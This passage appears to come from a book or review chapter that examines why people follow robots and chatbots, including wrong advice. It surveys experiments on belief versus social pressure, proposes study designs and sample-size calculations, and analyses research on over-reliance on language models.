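The robots in these experiments only gave their own answers, but *The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021) tested a robot that told people what to do. In the study, 180 psychology students, 154 of them women, played a computer game with 30 balloons. Each press of the space bar inflated a balloon a little and earned a penny. Students could bank the money at any point, but if the balloon burst, they lost what they had earned on it.

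A third of the students played alone. Another third played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. For the rest, Pepper gave the instructions and also commented on the game, asking questions such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when a student stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon.

The median student who received encouragement pumped 23% more often and burst 38% more balloons than the median student who played alone. Students beside the silent robot behaved much like those who were alone. In earlier studies, the mere presence of human peers made people take more risks. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that the silent robot had no such effect because the students did not feel judged by it. That would be consistent with the finding that adults were not embarrassed to contradict Snap, Crackle and Pop.

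The students rated the robot about the same on average when it encouraged them (3.40 out of 5) as when it stayed silent (3.34), so a higher opinion of it doesn't seem to explain why encouragement led them to take more risks. But the score combines perceived intelligence with likeability, safety and how alive or humanlike the robot seemed, so it is a poor measure of perceived competence. The encouragement may also have conveyed information. If the robot that has just explained the rules asks why you stopped, you may reasonably suspect that you stopped too soon.

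That suspicion would have been right. Each balloon was equally likely to burst on any pump from the first to the 128th, so someone who planned to stop after n pumps could expect to earn n(128 − n)/128 pence from it. That is about 23 pence for 30 pumps, 30.5 for 50, and a maximum of 32 for 64. By prodding people who stopped before 50, the robot moved them toward the most profitable strategy, and they earned about 20% more than those who played alone. The experiment shows that a robot can change how much risk adults take, but not that they over-relied on it. A robot that urged people to go well past 64 pumps would test for over-reliance.

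Hanoch and colleagues also think the encouragement overrode the students' own experience. After a balloon burst, students who played alone pumped about 19% less than before, whereas students who received encouragement did not cut back. However, the students beside the silent robot did not cut back significantly either, so the encouragement may not have been the reason.

### Authority and commands

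People go along with their peers to avoid standing out, but they obey an authority because they accept that it may tell them what to do or worry about what will happen if they refuse. A single robot can't outnumber anyone, but it could have authority. *Mind in the Machine* lists robots not seeming authoritative among the suggested reasons why people do not conform to them.

This distinction could explain why adults ignore three robots that call out the wrong line, yet most participants in Salem's house experiment poured orange juice over a plant when one robot asked them to. The three robots didn't ask the participant to do anything, whereas the home-care robot made a direct request, and refusing a request is more awkward than disagreeing about a line.

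Compliance with a robot's request is weak evidence of the robot's authority unless people would rather refuse. Hanoch's students had money to gain by listening, so their behaviour is weak evidence of obedience. The orange juice request is a better test, but people may have complied because they thought the robot was acting for the researchers, just as people in the mock fire may have followed the labelled robot because they thought it was acting for whoever ran the building. To show that a robot has authority of its own, researchers would need to compare it with a recorded message making the same request on the same people's behalf.

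### A robot against a crowd

Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, studied how people evacuate when a robot's directions can conflict with the example of other people. They tested 480 online participants in a simulated office, about 60 in each of eight conditions. A robot first guided the participant to a meeting room, either directly or by way of a figure of eight around an office. Then an emergency began, and the participant had 40 seconds to find an exit. The robot directed participants to the right, while in half of the conditions animated people ran to the left. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away.

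The way robots guided participants also varied. In some conditions, one robot led the way and stopped or came closer if the participant did not follow. In others, three stationary robots pointed out the route, each directing the participant to the next.

| Method | Earlier guidance | Followed the robot, no crowd | Followed the robot, crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot led the way | Direct | 75% | 45% |
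| One robot led the way | Roundabout | 60% | 12% |
| Three robots pointed | Direct | 27% | 2% |
| Three robots pointed | Roundabout | 19% | 3% |

The crowd drew people away from the robot in every condition. If participants had seen the robot as in charge, as they might see a fire warden, more of them should have stayed with it. But the pointing robots did badly even without a crowd, so many participants may not have understood what they were supposed to do.

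The crowd probably influenced participants mostly by giving them information, rather than through social pressure. An online participant has little reason to fear the disapproval of animated figures, but people who run in one direction may know where the exit is. Nayyar and Wagner also treat the crowd's movement as extra information, so they do not test its effect statistically. In a real corridor, someone walking the other way alone might feel embarrassed as well as doubtful.

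The robot's earlier mistake, guiding people by a roundabout route, had a much larger effect when there was a crowd to follow instead. It halved the odds that people would follow the robot when there was no crowd, and cut them to about a sixth when there was one. People saw the mistake before any crowd appeared, so it presumably lowered their opinion of the robot by the same amount in both cases. But someone who thinks poorly of a guide may still follow it if they have no better option, as may have happened in the mock fire.

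## Experimental designs that separate belief from pressure

Many of the experiments so far, including the one in which Salomons and colleagues let players know they were outnumbered, changed both what people believed and the pressure on them at once. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to change belief or pressure while holding the other fixed. The table lists six ways to attempt this. Its predictions assume that people have only one reason for following a robot.

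| What the researcher changes | What stays fixed | If people follow out of belief | If people follow under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers are private or public | The advice and what people know about the robot | No difference | They follow less in private |
| The same advice comes from a robot, a person or a computer | The content of the advice | They follow the source they think most accurate | They follow the source they would least like to contradict |
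| The robot has a good or a bad record | The task and the audience | They follow the better robot more | No difference |
| The question is obvious or ambiguous | The robot and the audience | They follow only when unsure | They follow on obvious questions too, if the pressure is strong |
| Right answers earn little or a lot | The advice and the audience | Little difference | They follow less for high pay |
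| The robot or the experimenter is present or absent | The content of the advice | No difference | They follow less when the one they want to please is away |

### Changing the pressure

Privacy reduces pressure only if people believe their answers are private. Many of Deutsch and Gerard's participants sat behind partitions without realising that nobody could identify their answers, so a researcher should ask people afterwards who they thought would see their answers. In the picture-matching game that Salomons and colleagues ran in 2018, the screen showed first votes as anonymous crosses, but a player who saw three crosses on one card and a single cross on the card she had chosen knew who had disagreed with her. Final answers were public in both groups, so the experiment can't show how often players would have switched in private.

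An audience can also push people away from a machine, as it did with Almog's workers, who feared looking unsure. If some participants think the audience wants them to agree with the robot and others think it wants independence, the two effects may cancel out, and the researcher would find no difference between public and private answers even though everyone felt pressure. It helps to make clear what the audience wants, or at least to ask participants what they thought it wanted.

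Removing the robot and the experimenter separately can show whom people are trying to please. In Salomons and colleagues' experiment, the experimenter left the room after a practice round, so players who switched their answers were not giving in to a person at the table. The robots were still there, however. Zonca and colleagues kept every partner out of sight while participants judged lengths, but participants still had an audience because they were told that the partner would see their final decisions. Removing a robot may also change what people think of it, since the drone operators in Holbrook's experiment rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent than its projection.

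Researchers can add pressure instead of taking it away. In *Active Peer Pressure In Human-Robot Interaction* (Katsila, 2018), robots said whether they agreed with a person's choices in a visual task. If the person already knows which answer the robots prefer, the robots' complaints add pressure but little new information. However, a robot that objects loudly may also seem surer of its answer, so its remarks would have to express disappointment without suggesting confidence.

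Higher pay for right answers should also weaken pressure, according to the choice model. Zonca and colleagues told participants that their pay would depend on the accuracy of their first and final estimates. The participants seem to have believed this, although everyone received a fixed amount. Because all the groups heard the same promise, the experiment could not show whether money weakens pressure. To test that, researchers would need to offer some people much more than others. They would also need to announce the amount only after the first answer, because people who expected more money might study the question harder, become surer of their own answers and follow the robot less for that reason.

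### Changing the belief

Attributing the same advice to different sources keeps its content fixed, but small details can still give people different impressions of each source. Zonca and colleagues showed the supposed robot's answers after about 2.5 seconds and the supposed human's after 1.5 to 1.75 seconds, because people would expect a robot to take longer to touch a screen. They also told participants that the delays were arbitrary, so that no one would judge the partner by its speed.

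The bigger difficulty is that a human adviser, though a useful comparison, isn't a neutral one. People may think a human less accurate than a robot and also find a human harder to contradict. Hertz, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *Mixing It Up*, assigned participants to five groups with different proportions of humans and machines. This design can show whether people yield more as the number of humans rises, but not whether they yield out of respect for the humans' judgement (informational influence) or out of embarrassment (normative influence). Hertz and Wiese (2018), in *Under Pressure*, varied the type of task as well as how humanlike the group was, which helps because embarrassment should matter on easy tasks too. According to González-Oliveras and colleagues, research that isolated the two influences found more normative influence from humans than from machines, but similar informational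 influence from humans, robots and computers.

In Zonca and colleagues' study, among participants whose first estimates happened to be far from their partner's, those with the robot gave its answers about 0.16 more weight over the whole task than those with the human did. Among participants whose first estimates were close to their partner's, the gap was about 0.08 and not significant. The researchers infer that people with the robot took a large disagreement as a sign that they needed its help, whereas people with the human or computer took it as a sign that the partner was unreliable. This is a difference in belief, and giving every group identical advice is a good way to expose it. But splitting each group in half left only about a dozen people per half, and finding one gap significant and the other not does not show that the gaps differ.

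Researchers can change belief more directly by telling people how accurate the robot has been or letting them watch it succeed or fail. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), Robinette said his team had expected people not to follow a robot that had proven untrustworthy on the way to the conference room. But the team reported no estimates of the robot's ability from before the alarm, which would have shown whether its poor guidance had changed people's opinion of it.

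Participants are less likely to miss a robot's track record if researchers state it, and if the record is true, researchers can check participants' estimates against it. Using the same sentence for every robot, with only the number changed, makes participants less likely to take a poor record as permission to ignore the robot.

Researchers can make people surer of their own answers by asking questions that people almost never get wrong alone. If participants still follow a robot's wrong answer, that is good evidence of pressure. If they don't, that is much weaker evidence against pressure, because mild pressure moves only people who are already unsure. Participants may also find a question less obvious than the researcher does. For example, someone who hears several others choose the wrong line in a line-matching task may wonder whether she has misunderstood the instructions. Researchers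 can have a separate group answer the questions alone to find out how hard they are, and can ask each participant how sure she is before she hears any advice.

### Measuring what people believe

Before the robot gives any advice, participants should estimate how many questions out of 100 it will get right and how many they will get right themselves. Suppose someone expects the robot to get 80 right and herself 60, but the robot actually gets 60 and she gets 70. She overrates the robot by 20 questions and underrates herself by 10, and both mistakes make her more willing to follow it.

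Ratings on other scales can't show whether people overestimate a robot. Zonca and colleagues' participants rated the robot's accuracy 6.24 out of 10, but nobody can say what rating an average error of 10% deserves. Salomons and colleagues' questionnaire included an item saying that the robots were better at the game. A player who agrees with it may be overrating the robots, underrating herself, or right.

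When people are asked to rate a robot matters as much as the scale they use. Zonca and colleagues asked participants to rate their own accuracy after they had judged lengths alone and before the partner gave any answers. If the researchers had also asked about the partner at that point, they could have seen whether participants started out with a higher opinion of the robot than of the computer.

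Paying people for accurate estimates gives them a reason to think about the numbers and means they lose money by flattering the robot. The bonus can shrink with the square of the error. Someone who thinks the robot is equally likely to score 60 or 90 then does best by saying 75, the average she expects, whereas a bonus for exact hits would tempt her to say 60 or 90. At the end, the researcher can draw lots to decide whether to pay each person for her estimates or for her answers, so that she can't use one to insure against the other.

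Asking for the estimates may itself change behaviour. A person who has just compared the robot with herself may rely on that comparison more than she otherwise would. Researchers can test this by asking only half of the participants for estimates and checking whether both halves follow the robot equally often.

### Why a link between ratings and following is not enough

People who rate a robot after following it may be justifying what they did, as perhaps the geometry students were. González-Oliveras and colleagues link this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new information clashes with what they believe. People may also misremember their own actions. Recordings of evacuees' movements often conflict with what the evacuees say they did (Wagner, 2021, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*).

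Asking early avoids these problems but leaves another. Researchers often use mediation analysis to test whether a manipulation works by changing a belief. They estimate how much the manipulation changes the belief, then how strongly the belief is associated with behaviour among people who received the same manipulation. Multiplying the two gives the "indirect effect", the part of the manipulation's effect that supposedly passes through the belief.

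An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A researcher puts an official badge on a robot for a randomly chosen half of the participants. Half the people in each group are accommodating by temperament, so they rate the robot more kindly and follow it more readily. Suppose that beliefs about the robot don't affect anyone's behaviour, and that the badge makes people follow only because refusing an official robot feels awkward. The badge also raises their opinion of the robot.

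| Participants | Badge | Expected number right out of 100 | Share who follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | No | 70 | 60% |
| Accommodating | Yes | 80 | 80% |
| Independent | No | 50 | 20% |
| Independent | Yes | 60 | 40% |

The badge raises the estimate by 10. Among people who saw the same robot, those whose estimates are 20 higher are 40 percentage points more likely to follow it, or 2 points for each unit. The indirect effect is therefore 10 × 2, or 20 points, which is the badge's whole effect. The analysis would attribute all of it to belief, even though belief had no effect on following.

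The mistake arises because the researcher randomly assigned the badges but not the beliefs. People with different opinions of the robot also differed in temperament, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. Measuring temperament would help in this example, but researchers can't measure everything that might affect both ratings and behaviour. They learn more by changing the belief directly, with as little effect on pressure as possible.

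### A two-by-two design

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying both whether people answer in private and how accurate the robot is said to be. Suppose people judge from photographs whether welds are sound or faulty, and get 70% right alone. Two computer programs have already judged the experiment's 20 photographs, and one got 12 right and the other 18. The robot gives one program's answers, so a researcher can truthfully describe it as 60% or 90% accurate. The main analysis uses only the first photograph, to which both programs gave the same wrong answer. The robot's advice is therefore identical in both cases, and participants have not yet seen how well it does on the other photographs.

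Each participant would go through the same steps:

1. She judges the first photograph alone and in private.
2. She reads the robot's record.
3. She estimates how many of the 20 photographs the robot will get right, and how many she will.
4. She hears the robot's answer.
5. She gives her final answer, either aloud to the robot and the experimenter or on an unnamed form with both of them out of the room.

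People whose first answer is wrong already agree with the robot, so the researcher leaves them out. This doesn't bias the comparison, because they answered before learning anything about the robot or the audience.

The figures below are invented. They show the share of people who switch to the robot's answer.

| If the cause is | Private, 60% robot | Private, 90% robot | Public, 60% robot | Public, 90% robot |
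|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief only | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Pressure only | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 10% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

If only belief matters, the better record adds 40 percentage points and the audience adds nothing. If only pressure matters, the audience adds the 40 points and the better record adds nothing, and the 10% who switch in private are presumably having second thoughts. If both matter, the audience raises the share of people who follow the robot with the 60% record from 10% to 25%. Because the researcher assigned people at random, those in public should have had the same beliefs on average as those in private.

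People who switch to the 60% robot in private matter most for the claim that people overestimate robots, because the average participant is more accurate than that robot. Their estimates of the robot's score and their own would help explain why they switched. Someone who expected 12 right answers from the robot and 10 from herself believed the robot's record but underrated herself, while someone who expected 17 from the robot overrated it despite having read its record.

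Whether privacy and accuracy interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other, can depend on the scale. In the mixed case, the better record raises the switching rate by 50 percentage points in public and only 40 in private, which suggests that an audience makes people pay more attention to accuracy. But the odds of switching rise ninefold in both settings, from 1/9 to 1 in private and from 1/3 to 3 in public. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results.

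The four groups would show whether belief can make people follow a robot, but not what people believe about a robot whose record they have never seen, which is the usual situation outside a laboratory. To find that out, the researcher could add a group that meets the robot that is 60% accurate without reading its record. If they expected about 18 right answers from it and followed it as often as people who had read that their robot was 90% accurate, the usual explanation would have strong support. If they expected 12 and followed it only in public, that explanation would look wrong.

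### How many people it takes

Suppose that 30% of people follow in one group and 50% in another. If a and b are these shares and m is their average, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the formula gives 3.72/0.04, or 93 people per group. In the weld experiment, about 30% of people would get the first photograph wrong on their own, so the researcher would have to recruit about 133 people per group to be left with 93.

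Published experiments on conformity and advice often have 25 or fewer people per group. Salomons and colleagues had 15 per group in their first picture game, Vollmer and colleagues had about 20, and Zonca and colleagues had 25. If each person made a single choice, a study with 15 people per group would detect a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who follow the robot only about one time in five, and a study with 25 about three times in ten. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30%, the share would have to reach about 69% with 25 people per group, or about 79% with 15.

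These studies can detect smaller differences than studies that record a single yes or no from each person, because an average over many answers is more precise. In Zonca and colleagues' study, each participant made 66 decisions. The average weight participants gave their partner's answers varied between people with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so groups of 25 gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12, which is roughly the gap they found between the robot and the human. The gap between the robot and the computer was about 0.08. If the true gap is that large, a repeat with the same number of participants would miss it about half the time.

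Collecting more answers from each person can't fully replace recruiting more people, because people differ from each other no matter how often each one answers. Repeated trials also change what people believe, and in an evacuation each person chooses only once.

Detecting an interaction requires more people than detecting a single difference, because the researcher is comparing two differences, each with its own error. Suppose an audience raises the share of people who follow the 60% robot from 30% to 50%, but leaves the share who follow the 90% robot at 70%. Detecting that interaction with 80% power requires about 173 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 700 in total, compared with 186 for the simple comparison. If the audience's two effects differed by 10 points instead of 20, the total would be about four times as large.

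### Another look at the mock fire

The mock fire experiment could separate belief from pressure much better with comparison groups. In one group, the robot would point to the back exit, as before. In a second, a human guide would indicate the same exit from the same spot, in a third, a plain lit sign would do so, and a fourth group would have no guide. The smoke should leave both routes open so that people can choose between them.

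The group without a guide would show how many people leave by the back exit anyway. The sign gives nearly the same information as a pointing robot, presumably on behalf of whoever runs the building, but people don't feel rude ignoring a sign. If people followed it as often as the robot, there would be little reason to think they found the robot especially knowledgeable or hard to refuse. The sign would have to be as noticeable as the robot, because few of the original volunteers noticed the marked exit. If people followed a human stranger with the same "Emergency Guide" label as readily as the robot, the experiment would have found trust in emergency guides rather than over-trust in robots.

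In Robinette and Howard's simulated emergency, 15 volunteers each went through seven scenarios, one with no robot and six in which a robot pointed to one of three exits. All of them followed a robot at least twice, but only a third did so every time. Testing the same people in every scenario requires fewer volunteers, but they know what to expect after the first one, and an experiment in a real building can surprise each person only once.

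The original volunteers filled in a survey about robots before the alarm. The researchers could have used it to ask how many out of ten visitors the robot would lead to an exit by the quickest route, and how many would find that route alone. To avoid giving the emergency away, they could have asked similar questions about delivering parcels and finding meeting rooms. If a volunteer expected the robot to do badly and herself to do well, but followed it anyway, that would be strong evidence against the explanation that people over-trust robots because they overestimate them.

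It is harder to establish whether people believed the fire was real. Before revealing that it was staged, the researcher could ask them how likely they had thought a real fire was when they opened the door. Some would claim to have known all along, so the researcher could also check how fast they walked and whether they stopped to collect their belongings. Dropping the sceptics and comparing the rest would be a mistake, because a glowing robot may make a fire look staged when a sign would not, and the people left in each group would then no longer be comparable.

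Wagner uses the share of people who follow the robot to measure both its usefulness and their trust in it. The share measures usefulness well, but he also recommends that evacuation robots look and act like authority figures, with police-style lights and forceful gestures, so that people comply. Such a robot might save lives, but the more commanding it is, the less researchers can infer from people's compliance about what they think it knows. A map of 60 people's movements in one of his group's simulations also shows some heading for the robot's exit before turning to go with the crowd. Recording only which exit they reached would miss that change of mind.

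Four groups of 93 would require 372 people, each facing smoke and an alarm. The largest comparable experiments are less than half that size. For *The effects of three environmental factors on building evacuation time*, researchers paid 160 people €20 each to take part in evacuations in a room with exit signs and a fire alarm, and analysed the results of 153. They recruited through newspapers, flyers and Facebook, and the participants' average age was about 50, so such research need not depend on students. Splitting 153 people into four groups would put about 38 in each, enough to detect a rise from 30% to a little over 60%.

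### Demand effects and realistic danger

Volunteers who suspect that a fire is staged may still do what they think the researcher wants. In the picture game, one player guessed at the study's purpose and acted against it, switching away from the robots' answer and explaining, "I was feeling manipulated". Demand effects can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of following.

Researchers can reduce the influence of participants' guesses about what the researcher wants by having someone who doesn't know the hypothesis run the session, and by asking participants at the end what they thought the experiment was about. To measure how strong this influence could be, they can tell one group that they expect most people to follow the robot, and another that they expect most people to ignore it. If the two groups behave almost alike, such guesses probably don't explain much. If they behave very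 differently, a smaller hint in the original experiment could have produced its result. The hints must be only about what the researchers expect, not about how good the robot is, or they will also change participants' beliefs about the robot.

Making the danger convincing reduces one kind of demand effect, because people who think they may burn care more about escaping than about pleasing a scientist. But Wagner points out that people react with fight or flight only if they believe they may be in danger, and that a person who panics in a sham emergency may get hurt. If the emergency does not convince them, the data are of doubtful value. An ethics board must also approve the plan, and participants already know that they are in an experiment. At a university, word that the fire is fake spreads quickly, so Wagner advises running the whole study within a few days and nights, which makes it even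 harder to test hundreds of people one at a time.

As a compromise, Wagner prefers to test many variables in simulation or virtual reality and then repeat the most promising comparisons in real buildings. His group has tried to confirm its simulations with physical experiments, with mixed results, so a factor that makes no difference in simulation may still matter in a real building. Researchers can also avoid danger altogether by having people lose money for wrong answers. The weld experiment could use real stakes this way without lying to anyone. However, losing money is unlikely to frighten people the way smoke does, so this design can't show whether fear makes them more willing to obey or less able to judge what a robot knows.

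## Whether the same explanation holds for advice from AI systems

People usually ask chatbots questions alone, with no robot in front of them, no group to see them disagree, and nobody waiting to find out whether they obey. The pressures that might explain why people obeyed the robot in the mock fire or orange juice experiments are therefore weaker or absent. But chatbots write fluently and confidently on almost any subject, and they usually give reasons.

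People still follow wrong answers from chatbots, possibly for several reasons. A user may overrate the system's ability or underrate her own. She may find its reasons convincing regardless of how capable she thinks it is, as some of the geometry students may have done with the robot's. She may accept an answer because she is busy and checking it is tedious, a reason that hardly applied to people in a smoky hallway. Some social influence may also remain, for example if the system speaks in a human voice or her employer expects her to use it.

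### What people think language models know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that answers from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were correct. Each person judged 40 answers. The researchers knew which answers were right, so they could compare these estimates directly with the model's accuracy, which a rating from 1 to 10 doesn't allow.

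In the first set of experiments, 80 people saw multiple-choice exam questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and 42 people saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, PaLM 2 on 50% and GPT-4o on 63%, and people generally overestimated these rates. With GPT-3.5, people's estimates differed from how often such answers were right by an average of about 29 percentage points, mostly because the estimates were too high.

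The choice of questions may account for part of this. The researchers picked them so that the models' low-confidence answers appeared about as often as high-confidence ones, which probably made the models less accurate than they would be on an ordinary exam. A participant who had a roughly correct idea of a model's usual accuracy would then have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right one the higher probability only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities for their answers, which participants couldn't see, were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The models' explanations conveyed little of that information to participants.

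In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest kind had about nine words and gave only an answer and how sure the model was. People thought an answer was more likely to be right when the explanation was longer, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Since the researchers balanced the lengths across questions, this is good evidence that length itself raises people's opinion of an answer. When a person can explain something at length, that is some sign that they know about it, but a language model can write at length about a wrong answer too.

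People responded sensibly to the wording. They gave lower probabilities to answers that began with "I am not sure" than to answers that began with "I am somewhat sure", and the highest to answers that sounded certain.

Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants how well they themselves would do on similar questions. The median estimate ranged from 30% for topics such as high-school physics to 45% for topics such as world history. These estimates look realistic, since people without specialist training had scored about 35% on similar questions in earlier research. So participants were right that the model was more accurate than they were, but they overestimated its accuracy. The first two parts of the claim were both true here, but not for the people who judged lengths with iCub.

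People can overrate an AI system and still rely on it slightly less than they should. After estimating how likely each multiple-choice answer was to be right, participants gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. Their accuracy was almost the same as the model's, at 51% against 52% with GPT-3.5 and 45% against 47% with PaLM 2. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions, so they would have scored slightly higher by always agreeing with it.

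More accurate beliefs also made little difference to people's answers. The researchers reanalyzed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, so that unsure wording went with doubtful answers. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth, but their own answers were no more accurate, since they could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

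This experiment can't show how often any one person over-relied, because nobody answered the questions alone first. Steyvers and colleagues also used models that are now old, and people may have revised their opinion of chatbots since. Still, overestimating a system and being misled by it did not always go together in the experiment, which is the important result for the argument here.

### Adopting a chatbot's wrong answers

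More recent experiments seem to show people being badly misled. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

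In the first study, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 had a chatbot based on GPT-4o on the same page as each puzzle. The second group could ask the chatbot anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation in both cases. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

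People who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 80% figure overstates the over-reliance. For every 100 puzzles the chatbot got wrong, people consulted it on about 53 and adopted its answer on about 42, but they solved only about 14 fewer than people who worked alone. If the chatbot had no effect on the puzzles where people didn't adopt its answer, only about a third of the wrong answers they adopted replaced a right one. On the rest, they would have been wrong anyway, probably often with the same tempting answer.

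The chatbot was no worse at the puzzles than its users. It was right about half of the time, and people working alone were right 46% of the time. People who had the chatbot solved about 51%, averaged over its right and wrong answers, so even this sabotaged assistant probably didn't reduce their accuracy overall. But it did make them more confident in their answers. Their confidence averaged 77 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 among people who worked alone. If we read these ratings as percentages, people were overconfident by about 20 points without the chatbot and by about 26 with it.

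The gap between 71% and 32% also does not show how carefully people checked the answers. Someone who reads the chatbot's explanation closely and is convinced by it gives the same wrong answer as someone who copies it without reading. But people rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones (20% against 7%), so at least some of them were checking.

### Belief, effort and the chatbot

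Many of these people probably thought the chatbot was more accurate than it was. Few would expect an assistant to get half of such short puzzles wrong, and participants may also have assumed that it worked because researchers had supplied it. But their expectations came from ordinary chatbots, and this one had hidden instructions to give wrong answers, so they could have judged the chatbots they use every day accurately and still been badly wrong about this one.

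Shaw and Nave did find that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. With each standard deviation increase in people's scores on a three-question scale of trust in AI, the odds that they would follow a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high. However, people filled in the scale after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have raised their trust in it, as may have happened with the students who gave in to the robot. A general trust scale also can't show whether someone expected the chatbot to get five of the seven puzzles right or all seven.

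People who did better on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers. They may have been more confident in their own ability or better at noticing wrong answers, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the second study, 485 people could use the chatbot, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, with 450 participants, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The figures for working alone come from one puzzle that everyone in these two studies answered without the chatbot.

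| Study and condition | Solved alone | Followed the chatbot when it was right | Followed the chatbot when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 46% | 93% | 80% |
| Second study, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 75% |
| Second study, 30 seconds | 33% | 67% | 72% |
| Third study, no reward or feedback | 42% | 88% | 80% |
| Third study, reward and feedback | 64% | 92% | 58% |

The 30-second time limit didn't make people follow wrong answers more often, as it should have if they followed them mainly because they had no time to think. But 30 seconds may have been too short for some people to ask the chatbot and read its reply.

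In the third study, the reward and feedback made participants follow right answers more and wrong answers less. Changing the weld inspector's beliefs or the pressure on her would not have both effects, because in that model she can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The simplest explanation is that the participants put more effort into the puzzles. With the reward and feedback, they also solved far more puzzles when they worked alone, and a person who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can see that 10 cents is wrong.

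This suggests that people in the other conditions sometimes followed the chatbot's advice because they didn't bother to check it. Saving effort is a different reason from belief or pressure, though it depends partly on belief, since people have less reason to check a source they think is nearly always right. Shaw and Nave changed the reward and the feedback together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Feedback would have shown people that the chatbot made mistakes and given them practice at puzzles with a catch.

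People who received rewards and feedback still adopted 58% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave when they consulted it. Shaw and Nave argue that if people deferred to the chatbot mainly because they thought it was accurate, being told of its errors should have made them defer less. But each person had the chatbot for only six puzzles, and it got about three of them wrong, so the test was nearly over by the time someone had seen enough mistakes to stop trusting it.

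### Following an AI that is better than its user

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was about as accurate as the people using it. Outside the laboratory, an AI system is often more accurate than its user, and in those cases following a wrong answer is even weaker evidence of what the user believes about the system.

Suppose a person would get 70 of 100 questions right on her own, an AI system would get 85 right, and their errors are independent. If she always adopts the AI's answer, she gets 85 right instead of 70. On average, she corrects 25.5 wrong answers but replaces 10.5 right answers with wrong ones.

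Like the clerk beside the better robot, she is by definition over-relying on the advice in each of those questions. But always following it may be the best she can do, since she doesn't know which 15 answers are wrong.

Overestimating the AI would not change this policy. If she thought it was right 95% of the time, she would still always follow it and still be right 85% of the time. To do better, she has to reject some of its answers. Because the AI alone is right more often than she alone is, she must be about two and a half times as likely to reject its answer when it is wrong as when it is right. Otherwise, she loses more right answers by rejecting its advice than she gains.

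The table shows the outcomes for questions where only one of them is right. Two rows use the rates at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected the chatbot's answers in the first study and in the third study with rewards and feedback. Those rates cover all the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, so they are only a rough guide.

| What she does | Right out of 100 | Right answers of her own that she gives up |
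|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 70 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 85 | 10.5 |
| Rejects 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones | 85.3 | 8.4 |
| Rejects 42% of its wrong answers and 8% of its right ones | 87.5 | 6.1 |
| Always knows which of them is right | 95.5 | 0 |

With the first study's rates, being sceptical makes her score almost no higher than if she followed the AI blindly. Even with the third study's rates, she scores 17 more than she would alone, despite giving up six right answers.

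If she and the AI tended to miss the same questions, she would have fewer right answers to lose by following its advice, and fewer to gain. For example, if both were wrong on 10 questions instead of 4.5, she would be right and the AI wrong on only 5.

An overestimate does harm when a user decides whether to check the AI's answers. Suppose that checking an answer in a textbook takes her two minutes and always reveals whether it is right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she spends about 13 minutes checking for each error she finds. If she believes it is right 95% of the time, she expects to spend 40 minutes per error and may reasonably decide not to check. Her false belief then leaves her with errors the textbook would have revealed, even though it didn't make her choose the AI's answers over her own.

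The older models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments answered exam questions more accurately than untrained people had answered similar ones, even on the questions where participants rejected the models' answers. Later models are more accurate, so a typical user asking about an unfamiliar subject is probably in the same position as the person with 70 right answers, or a worse one.

An expert may not benefit from always following an AI's advice in her own field. If she is right 95% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time, always following it would give her ten fewer right answers per 100 than relying on her own judgment. A specialist who did that would have to be overrating the AI, underrating herself, saving effort or yielding to pressure. Asking her to estimate her own accuracy and the AI's would help show which.

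### A voice without a body

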